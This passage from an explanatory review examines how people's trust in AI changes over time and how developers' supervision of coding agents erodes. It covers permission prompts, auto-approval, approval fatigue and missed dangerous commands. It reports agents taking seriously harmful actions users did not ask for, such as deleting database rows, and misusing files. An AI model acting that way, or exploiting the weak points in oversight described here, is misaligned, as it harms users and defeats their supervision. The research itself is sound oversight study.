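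In each session, the system's two recommendations were either both right or both wrong. The researchers randomly assigned people to eight groups, covering every possible order of good and bad sessions, and measured trust with a 12-item questionnaire at the end of each session.

Trust fell significantly when a bad session followed a good one. When the system was wrong in the first session and right in the next two, trust rose after each good session. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that participants in this group thought the system was learning. In the other groups, another session of the same quality changed trust only slightly. The researchers conclude that trust develops slowly, but it responded quickly when the system's accuracy changed.

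Reliance changed too. In the group whose system was always wrong, the share of people who asked for its recommendation fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. In the group whose system was always right, the share who asked stayed at around 70%, but the share of those people who then submitted the recommended house rose from 35% to 89%.

A good start also had a cost, which the researchers did not analyse separately. Their published percentages imply these counts for people who asked for help and got a wrong recommendation:

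| Earlier sessions | Wrong recommendations submitted |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| One bad session | 4 of 52 (8%) |
| One good session | 27 of 75 (36%) |
| Two good sessions | 4 of 37 (11%) |

People were nearly five times as likely to submit a wrong house after one good session as after one bad session. The rate was back to 11% after two good sessions, so the higher rate after one may not be the start of complacency. Practice may explain the drop, since participants across all groups found the right house in 92% of searches in the third session, compared with 66% in the second. The counts are small, and the same person can appear twice in a row.

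### How long the first impression lasted

Tolmeijer and colleagues describe first impressions as highly influential. Their main evidence comes from groups that had one good session and two bad ones. Average trust over the three sessions was significantly higher when the good session came first than when it came last (p = 0.013).

That difference can arise even if people give first impressions no special weight. Suppose someone weighs every session equally, so their trust always equals the share of good sessions so far. If only the first of three sessions is good, their trust is 100%, then 50%, then 33%, an average of 61%. If only the last is good, their trust is 0%, 0%, then 33%, an average of 11%.

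The same person would also average 89% if two good sessions came before a bad one, and 39% if the bad session came first. In the experiment, the order made no significant difference for people who had two good sessions. They seem to have judged the system more by its latest session than by its overall record, although with groups of about 25, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

A good first session did affect behaviour two days later, when people accepted over a third of the wrong recommendations. Among those who then had a second bad session, the rate fell to 4 of 29 (14%). This quick decline is closer to the temporary overreliance described in *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* than to a lasting bias. These results don't show what happens when nothing contradicts a good first impression for months.

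### Delivery planning and logistics work

In the thesis's delivery-planning experiment, the researchers varied how well the AI performed, how they presented it and how uncertain the task was across the four sessions. Because they controlled the AI's performance, they could compare people's trust and reliance with what its performance warranted at the time.

The thesis's studies show that people do not always adapt well when an AI gets better or worse. The AI's performance was a key influence on trust and reliance, but task features and social and ethical considerations also mattered.

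Those considerations were prominent in interviews with logistics experts, which Kahr and colleagues report in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025). The experts had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. They could clearly describe its flaws but had come to trust it anyway.

Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust by making the system harder to understand and control. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, a message announcing a model update restored trust better than a promise, but that message announced a single repair after an obvious run of failures. When a planner has spent a year learning where a system goes wrong, every update may make some of that knowledge obsolete, even if the system improves on average.

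The experts also overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, a planner might reject the most efficient schedule because it gives one driver all the late shifts. A study that scored answers against the most efficient schedule would count this as underreliance, even though the planner never doubted that the system had found the most efficient one. Over years of real work, people may therefore rely on a system less without trusting it less.

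### Gig drivers and uncertain earnings

People who use AI at work also get messier feedback than participants in a laboratory. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 51 people who drove or made deliveries for apps such as Uber and DoorDash in four US cities. A tool recommended which hours they should work and estimated their earnings from what drivers had earned in those hours the month before. Participants were to use it on seven days within two weeks and rate their trust at the end of each day.

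Drivers found out what they had earned, but a bad day could reflect weak demand or poor tips as easily as a bad estimate. They felt they had earned about as much as the tool had estimated on 49% of the days they reported on, more on 23%, and less on 28%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that both first impressions of the tool's accuracy and later experience shaped trust. The evidence on first impressions is suggestive. In a 2024 version of the paper, drivers who felt they had earned at least the estimated amount on the first day ended with trust about half a point higher on a five-point scale, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Three of the seven drivers interviewed said the first day or two affected how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the study.

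The researchers also varied how the tool displayed uncertainty. One group of drivers saw only average earnings by the hour and week. A second group saw daily totals instead of the weekly total. A third saw a range from a pessimistic to an optimistic estimate. A fourth saw the same range with hedged wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

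In the 2025 analysis, ranges increased trust and reliance at first and increased them further with repeated use, while hedged wording had the opposite effect. Telling users about uncertainty therefore does not have to reduce their trust in a tool. A driver can use a range to plan, for instance by working an extra hour if the low end wouldn't cover the rent, whereas hedged wording gives no figure to plan with.

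The result for hedging is fragile, however. The 2024 version counted drivers who skipped the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool. By that measure, drivers who saw hedged wording relied on it significantly more than those who saw the basic display, mainly because fewer of them dropped out. With about 13 drivers per display and conflicting results from two analyses, the study is weak evidence about hedging either way.

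### Four weeks with a chatbot

*Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) is the only one of these longer studies to involve a language-model chatbot. Twenty-seven Swedes and Norwegians aged between 20 and 30 used My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, however they liked for four weeks in 2024. They answered open-ended questions after one week, halfway through and at the end.

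Most participants found My AI helpful for everyday matters, and one was pleased with a carbonara made from its instructions. But many would not rely on it for scientific or other factual questions, partly because it gave no sources. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was fairly specific, since it depended on the kind of question.

Participants' trust changed in different ways. Some said talking to My AI had become more natural and they had found new uses for it. Others became more critical as they noticed inaccurate answers, commercial content or a lack of transparency, and several said they would stop using it after the study. Nearly all were unsure what data it collected, and some distrusted it because they distrusted Snapchat. Experiments with an unbranded, simulated assistant do not measure this source of distrust.

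In the essay-writing study by Park and colleagues, by contrast, trust rose slightly with each turn. The two results are compatible, because people may come to trust an assistant more over half an hour of successful help and then discover its limits in the following weeks. But My AI was a different product with different uses, and Landerberg and colleagues analysed written answers rather than trust ratings, so we can't compare the size of the changes.

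### The longer studies compared

| Study | Duration | Sample | Task | How users could judge accuracy | Measure | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | 3 sessions in a week | 201 online participants | House search | Checking the house themselves | Trust questionnaire, use of recommendations | Trust fell and recovered with accuracy |
| *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* | 4 sessions in 2 weeks | Experiment participants | Delivery planning | Experience as performance changed | Trust ratings, reliance | Trust and reliance took different courses |
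| Chen and colleagues | 7 days of use within 2 weeks | 51 gig drivers | Choosing working hours | Their own earnings | Daily trust ratings, intended use | Generally rose, but differed by display |
| Landerberg and colleagues | 4 weeks | 27 Snapchat users | Free use of a chatbot | Their own judgement | Open-ended surveys | Rose for some, fell for others |
| *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* | Several years | Logistics experts | Transport planning | Experience at work | Interviews | Rose despite known flaws |

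The two studies covering the longest periods of use rely on self-reports. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, some participants said that they verified a model's output completely but accepted its summaries without question.

### Why familiar users forgive errors

Kahr found that users familiar with an AI tolerate its errors. Familiarity may help trust recover, but it may also lead people to comply uncritically, according to *Patricia Kahr receives her Doctorate!*, the University of Zurich's short summary of her thesis.

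Users should tolerate errors that are consistent with the error rate they have already seen. Suppose a translator has used an assistant for 1,000 documents and found a serious mistake in 2% of them. If nothing has changed, there is a 33% chance of at least one such mistake in the next 20 documents, so a single mistake is no reason to trust the assistant less. But the chance of three or more is only about 1 in 140, so by the third mistake the translator should suspect that the assistant or the work has changed. A new user has no such baseline and can't tell an unusual run of errors from a normal one.

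Experience can make people both more forgiving of an assistant's mistakes and better at noticing problems. It can also make them forgive the third mistake as easily as the first. Both kinds of user could give the same answer on a trust questionnaire.

The logistics experts may have been the first kind, since they could say what was wrong with their system, but we can't tell from interviews how many of its mistakes they missed. The people who accepted wrong houses after one good session look more like the second kind, but they had far too little experience for us to infer much about years of use.

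Tolerance can also grow because a user's own skills decline. De Jong notes that long-term studies have examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they keep the ability to reason independently. De Jong also cites a study by Riedl and Bogert, which followed chess players over time and found that they improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback. A translator who no longer works without the assistant may notice fewer of its mistakes each year. Their trust would stay the same or rise, and they would seem more tolerant of errors they had not seen.

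### Dropout, self-selection and updates

In a long study, average trust can rise without anyone changing their mind if less trusting users drop out. Suppose 10 users rate their trust at 4 out of 5 and another 10 rate it at 2, for an average of 3. If five of the users who gave a 2 leave, the average rises to 3.33.

Dropout was a serious problem in the driver study. Only 33 of the 51 participants completed all seven days, and more people left under some displays than others. In the 2024 analysis, trust was lower on days when drivers felt they had earned less than the estimate, but this gap shrank by about 0.12 points a day and would have closed by the fifth day. Drivers may have become more tolerant with familiarity, or the least tolerant drivers may have left after their first disappointments. The statistical model allowed each driver a different baseline, which reduces the problem, but it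 can't recover the ratings people would have given after leaving.

In the house-search study, 52 of the 255 people who started did not finish. The final groups were almost equal in size, so there is little sign that bad advice drove more people away than good advice. But 26 of those who finished never asked for a recommendation, and the researchers excluded their trust scores. The published test statistics imply that the main trust analysis included only 154 people. Its results therefore describe people willing to try the system, and may miss those who distrusted it from the start.

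The choice of participants can bias results even when few drop out. Of the 27 My AI users, 25 answered all three surveys, although several planned to give up the chatbot. The study kept people who might otherwise have left after a week, so it probably recorded more doubt than a survey of Snapchat's remaining My AI users would. The researchers also recruited through their personal and professional networks. The drivers all used an app for gig workers, so they may care more than most drivers about planning their earnings. Logistics staff may have had to use their planning system even if they didn't trust it, and the interviews would have missed anyone who quit because of it.

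Updates to an assistant also make changes in trust hard to interpret. If trust rises by half a point over six months while the company improves its assistant, users may have become complacent or may have correctly noticed the improvement. If trust stays level over those six months, it may have become too low for the improved assistant. The house-search system followed a fixed script and the drivers' estimates came from one month of past data, so researchers knew what people were responding to. This made the studies less realistic, since commercial assistants change often. Usage logs from coding agents cover many more people, but the agents' models have changed over the same period.

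Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the assistant the same test tasks at every stage and recording which version each person used. They could also ask people who leave why they left, and occasionally have the remaining users judge a few answers known to be wrong. If trust rose without a rise in the assistant's accuracy, and users missed more errors, that would be much stronger evidence of complacency than any of the longer studies has yet produced.

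## How people's supervision of AI agents changes with experience

Coding agents have produced the largest record of people supervising AI assistants over weeks and months. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, or about four hours per working day, which is longer than most trust experiments last. But usage logs show what people approved, not whether they read it first, and they seldom show whether it did any harm.

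### What a supervisor sees and decides

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it work and review the result. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the checkout page of an online shop. The agent may first propose a plan, which the developer can accept or send back. It then reads files, edits code and runs commands. When it needs permission for an action, it stops, and the developer can allow the action once, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. The developer can also interrupt at any moment. At the end, the developer can usually read a diff, which shows the lines the agent added and removed.

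Permission prompts often give developers little information about what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is less informative than a diff or a plan. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files or being open to such misuse. One of their examples is a prompt to run a Python file called setup.py. It looks like a routine installation step, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, which even a careful developer can't tell from the prompt.

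With standing permissions, users no longer decide whether to approve each command the permission covers. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without asking. This share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice is almost the same as allowing any command. 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

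A standing permission reflects how much the user trusted the agent when they granted it. If a later mistake lowers that trust, the agent can still run the permitted commands without approval until the user remembers to delete the permission.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

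Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to watching and intervening, perhaps with a better sense of when to intervene. Other data from the study offer some support for this. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so people can usually correct a mistake after seeing it.

A less reassuring interpretation is that people now check after the agent acts instead of before. A permission prompt makes the agent wait, but an interruption works only if the person is watching and reacts in time. Interrupting is good enough when an agent has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong page, but a command can delete a folder before anyone can react. Even if only 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, that is about four in every 500.

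Among the reports Zhong and colleagues studied that gave enough detail, users noticed the harm immediately in 83%, but could not recover everything they had lost in 40%. In 80 of the 290 reports, one contributing cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking for permission. People mostly publish reports when something has gone badly, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, but they show that noticing harm quickly may not be enough to prevent lasting losses.

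Most interruptions seem to have little to do with preventing harm. In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32% of interruptions). Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had all the help they needed. Claude classified these reasons, and some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

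*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. Asked why they stepped in, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task, 51% that it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A high interruption rate therefore shows that people are steering the agent, but is weaker evidence that they would catch a harmful action.

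People can also interrupt more turns while supervising each action less, if each turn contains more actions. Suppose a new user's agent takes 5 actions per turn and an experienced user's takes 20 (these numbers are invented). If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9%, the new user interrupts once every 100 actions and the experienced user once every 222.

The curves also may not show individuals changing. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Ruling that out would require a study that followed the same people from their first session.

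Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This measure differs from interruptions per turn, so the two trends may not conflict. We would expect this fall if people mainly step in to fix mistakes and the agent makes fewer of them.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

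Anthropic's August 2026 experiment replaced one prompt in each session with a dangerous command so that, unlike the usage logs, it had a known wrong answer, which was to approve that command. The 1,053 testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Only 13.6% of people refused the command. The automated classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so they added little to the automated check.

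Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people give each request less thought as they review more of them.

But fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the failure. If testers had kept refusing 17% of the commands throughout, they would have approved about 874 of them instead of 910. Even near the start, about five in six testers approved the command. Besides the rarity of dangerous commands, one reason may be that some testers already used coding agents at work and had a habit of clicking through prompts.

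Even the decline from 17% to 5% may not show that people became less careful, because Anthropic does not say that it randomised the length of sessions or the point at which the dangerous prompt appeared. Suppose half of the testers are careful and refuse 30% of dangerous commands, while the other half click quickly and refuse 3%. The average early in a session would be about 17%. Quick clickers get through more prompts, so they might make up nine in ten of the people who reach 50 prompts. The average would then be about 6%, even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

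Testers may also have been less careful than usual, since they weren't working on their own code and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Anthropic designed the test, chose to highlight this comparison, and published the results to defend making auto mode the default. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but an independent team might have chosen commands that people find easier to recognise, or testers with more at stake.

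Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

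These users had their own projects at stake, so low stakes probably don't fully explain what the testers missed. However, some users may never have been asked to approve the harmful action because an earlier standing permission covered it. People also chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the comparison can't show how often supervisors miss harmful actions in general.

### Do people judge plans better than prompts?

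Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans are easier to read, they arrive before the work has started, and there are far fewer of them. But a developer who rejects a plan may just want a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't show that people can tell a sound plan from a faulty one.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The agent planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions, do both or do neither. The table shows results for the 63 people who could do neither, with the researchers' rating of each plan:

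| Task | Plan rating (out of 5) | People who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the perfect ones. The clearest failure was the currency plan, which put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. The tutorial had explained how to write the steps, yet 89% of people trusted the plan.

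The credit card task shows a weakness in the researchers' measure of calibration, which counts anyone who trusted a flawed plan as wrong. The agent succeeded in 78% of runs despite the flawed plan, so most people who expected a correct outcome got one.

Giving people more control did not make their trust more accurate. People who could edit plans slightly improved the currency plan, but they also made good plans worse, lowering their average ratings from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Checking actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from about 6% to 23% when people could correct the agent's actions. Taking part in both planning and execution also made the work more demanding.

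People who had used automatic assistants more tended to trust the one in the experiment more (r = 0.28), but their trust matched the results slightly less well (r = −0.20). Both correlations are weak, and experienced users may differ from others in many ways. The experiment was a single sitting with six different tasks, so it didn't measure how supervision changes over time.

Clearer prompts may help more than extra control. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Each prompt described the action in plain language. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. People in the group that decided on every action allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unnecessary ones.

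These people refused a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. The two studies are hard to compare, though, because Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved a refusal. Some of the unnecessary actions were also fairly harmless. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce the trip publicly.

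Another group in the study first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. For 114 of their 140 rules, they told the agent to ask each time. They then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions it asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already taken precautions, though Yan did not test this. Some people also joined the group without random assignment. Participants reported feeling in control under every arrangement, so feeling in control is a poor indicator of how much a supervisor lets through.

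### Reviewing finished work

Many developers rely on a review of the finished code to catch what they let through earlier. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how this review changes with practice. On the code-sharing site GitHub, an agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the project. The study covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents.

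The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Many of the other reviews contained only comments, without an approval or rejection. Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

While the monthly approval rate for agents' pull requests was rising, the rate for human-written ones in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

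Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this better than justified trust does, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But if the agents were improving, approvals would rise and comments would fall even among reviewers who read every line, because good code gives them less to comment on. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so the study doesn't show that reviewers missed more errors.

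A smaller experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), did include known errors. In it, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automated checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that the checks didn't detect. People readily noticed the faults that made the checks fail. They often missed the undetected ones, and were often highly confident when they missed them.

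Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users beforehand. One described looking closely at first and becoming "mindless" once the system was doing a good job. Another started verifying things again after an assistant cited an article that didn't exist. Both accounts fit the feedback loops behind complacency. If people resume checking because they see failures, they will have few reminders to check an agent whose remaining faults are mostly hard to notice.

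### Habit, fatigue and deadlines

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, argue against treating a rising approval rate as rising trust. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

Trust was part of the reason, since 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable. But people also said they approved requests for reasons that had little to do with the agent. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after getting similar requests repeatedly. Another said that with three hours left to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing and ship it if a test passed. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue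 or the need to keep work moving.

Developers may skip reading most of an agent's prompts to save time, whatever they think of the agent. Anthropic says that prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A developer who gets 200 prompts in a day and spends 30 seconds on each will spend 100 minutes reading them.

These explanations differ in what should make people careful again. Someone who stopped reading because they trust the agent should start again after it makes a visible mistake. A tired supervisor may need only a break, and one with a deadline needs more time. Someone acting from habit may keep clicking even after their trust has fallen. None of these studies separated the causes experimentally, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

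The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that trust alone does not explain why people approve agents' actions without close review. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. If approvals depended only on trust, we would expect the opposite, because people who know about such problems have more reason to be wary. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The direction of cause is unclear, however, since some developers may have come across a problem because they approved actions carelessly.

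Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review would not reveal every action, because an agent can read a password file or send data to an outside service without leaving any trace in the finished code.

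Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. This is some evidence against the hopeful interpretation of Anthropic's February data, that experienced users give up routine approvals but supervise better in other ways. But approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible, and the survey did not measure whether anyone missed a dangerous one.

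Both surveys rely on self-reports, in which people probably describe themselves too favourably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, but only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous one. The samples and tasks were different, and people can read a command carefully without recognising the danger, but the gap is large enough to make self-reported care doubtful evidence of good supervision.

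Why a user approves an action matters for agent design as well as for research. Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past decisions when to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated clicks on "allow" are not enough to show that a user wants the system to decide for them in future. If a developer approved every request on the afternoon of a deadline, for example, the agent could keep taking the same actions for months without asking.

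## Which patterns warn of missed errors, and what keeps people checking

A company that runs an agent can count its users' clicks, but usually not the harmful actions they approved without noticing the harm. It would help to have a visible warning sign that tends to appear when a supervisor is missing errors. There are several candidates, each with a plausible mechanism, but most of the evidence concerns approvals, speed or stated trust rather than missed errors.

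### Approval rates when bad actions are rare

A long run of approvals without a refusal looks like an obvious sign of carelessness. But if 99% of an agent's prompts are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Someone who reads nothing and refuses one prompt in a hundred at random also approves 99%, and lets through almost every bad action. In general:

approval rate = (share of prompts that are safe × share of safe prompts approved) + (share that are bad × share of bad prompts approved)

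When dangerous prompts are rare, a reviewer's decisions on them barely change the overall approval rate. The rate therefore reflects how the reviewer treats safe prompts and gives almost no information about how they treat dangerous ones.

An unbroken run of approvals is slightly more informative. If 1% of prompts are bad, a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row, but only a 5% chance of approving 300 in a row. A supervisor who has done the latter has therefore probably missed something. If only one prompt in 1,000 is bad, it takes about 3,000 consecutive approvals to justify the same suspicion, and supervisors rarely know how common bad prompts are.

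A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of prompts, and the company's August figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

There is much better evidence that rarity itself makes people miss things. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. They distinguished between searchers missing a target because they can't tell it from its surroundings and missing it because they demand too much evidence before reporting it. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "nothing there" (by about 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from the surroundings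 did not reliably change.

If this carries over to agents, a supervisor who approves a dangerous command after weeks of harmless ones may still be able to recognise the danger, but needs stronger evidence before refusing. The size of the effect is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

Approvals can also mislead developers who train agents on them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that if tired supervisors approve anything that reads smoothly, this training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. They present no data showing that this has happened.

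### Faster reviews

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review time that falls while approvals hold steady. Research on baggage screening supports the idea. When threats are rare, people look at fewer objects, answer "no threat" faster, and miss more of the threats that do appear, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

However, practice also makes people faster, and time spent looking is a poor measure of attention. Some of the students who missed the life-support aid's error had opened every reading they needed. People can also detect more without looking longer. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, an intervention raised detection of rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, although people spent no more time on displays without a target and looked at no more items in them. They had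 become better at looking at the right kind of item.

Another sign Mitchell and colleagues propose is review time that does not rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. This sign is more useful, because practice alone would not explain why someone spends the same 40 seconds on a one-line change as on a change to 30 files. But a company that judged supervisors by their review times would encourage them to leave prompts open while they did something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

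### Broader standing permissions

A harmful action covered by a standing permission never reaches the supervisor, but it is unclear how often this happens. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some overlap. These are counts of published reports, so they don't show how much a broad permission raises the risk.

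When a user switches Anthropic's Claude Code to auto mode, the program suspends rules that allow any shell command or any Python script, because the commands that could do the most damage would otherwise bypass the automated classifier. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. The breadth of a user's permissions is therefore probably a better warning sign than their number.

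### Trust that moves without good evidence

Supervisors may also extend trust from work they can check to work they can't. In the picture-labelling study by Pareek and colleagues, people accepted more labels for obscure pictures when the AI had just labelled a familiar one correctly. Developers do something similar when they assume code is correct because it passes its automated tests. Mitchell and colleagues describe this shortcut based on interviews with experienced developers. Dissanayake and colleagues measured its result directly. Their 36 participants often missed faults that the tests did not detect, and were often highly confident when they missed them.

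There is less evidence about trust that returns after an apology or explanation without a fix. Esterwood and Robert's warehouse robot kept making the same mistake whatever it said, but the study mainly measured how much people said they trusted the robot, not how many wrong boxes they approved. In the study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people relied more on poor aids after an explanation of the aids' weaknesses, but that explanation was not meant to repair trust.

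A model update can make an assistant worse at some tasks without any visible sign. The nearest evidence on whether people notice comes from *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), which reports four experiments at Paderborn University with 131 people. Participants sorted 216 images with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three.

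Participants' ratings of trust and distrust did not change substantially when accuracy first fell to 75%. By then they had seen only one block of the worse advice, with about six errors instead of the usual two or three, so the drop would have been hard to notice. The ratings did change after accuracy fell further, but the paper's abstract says that trust rose, while its results section says that it fell.

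People who trusted the simulated AI more gained more from its right advice (r = 0.38) and lost more from its wrong advice (r = −0.39). High trust therefore went with more missed errors, but it accounted for only about 15% of the variation in them. Trust that stays high after an update is only weak evidence that the user is missing errors, but it is a reason to test the assistant again.

| Warning sign | How it could lead to missed errors | What the evidence measures | Strength |
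|---|---|---|---|
| Long run of approvals | Bad actions seem rare, so people need more evidence to refuse | Missed targets in visual search; mostly approvals for agents | Strong that rarity causes misses; weak that a run of approvals identifies a careless supervisor |
| Shorter inspection | People stop looking before they find the problem | Missed targets in visual search; mostly time or comments for agents | Moderate in visual search, weak for agents |
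| Broader standing permissions | Harmful actions never reach the supervisor | Reports of real harm, without rates | Moderate |
| Trust carried to work that is hard to check | Visible successes stand in for checks | Missed faults in one small coding study; accepted labels in another experiment | Moderate |
| Trust restored without a fix | People check less while the fault remains | Mostly stated trust | Weak |
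| Trust unchanged after an update | People judge the new version by the old one's record | Ratings and use of advice from a simulated AI | Weak |

None of these studies identified a warning sign in people supervising an agent and then counted the harmful actions they later missed. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers came closest. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, but the comparison may have been between different kinds of people.

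### Asking for approval less often

If too many prompts wear supervisors down, showing fewer could make them safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a model. An automated guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

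chance of catching a dangerous action at review *n* = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do while still catching every dangerous action. After that, their chance of catching one falls, but never below 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 possible actions of a coding agent, labelled by hand as safe, needing approval or fit to block. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduced the number that the guard wrongly let through, but it also tired the reviewer. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard sent about two-thirds of them for review:

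| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

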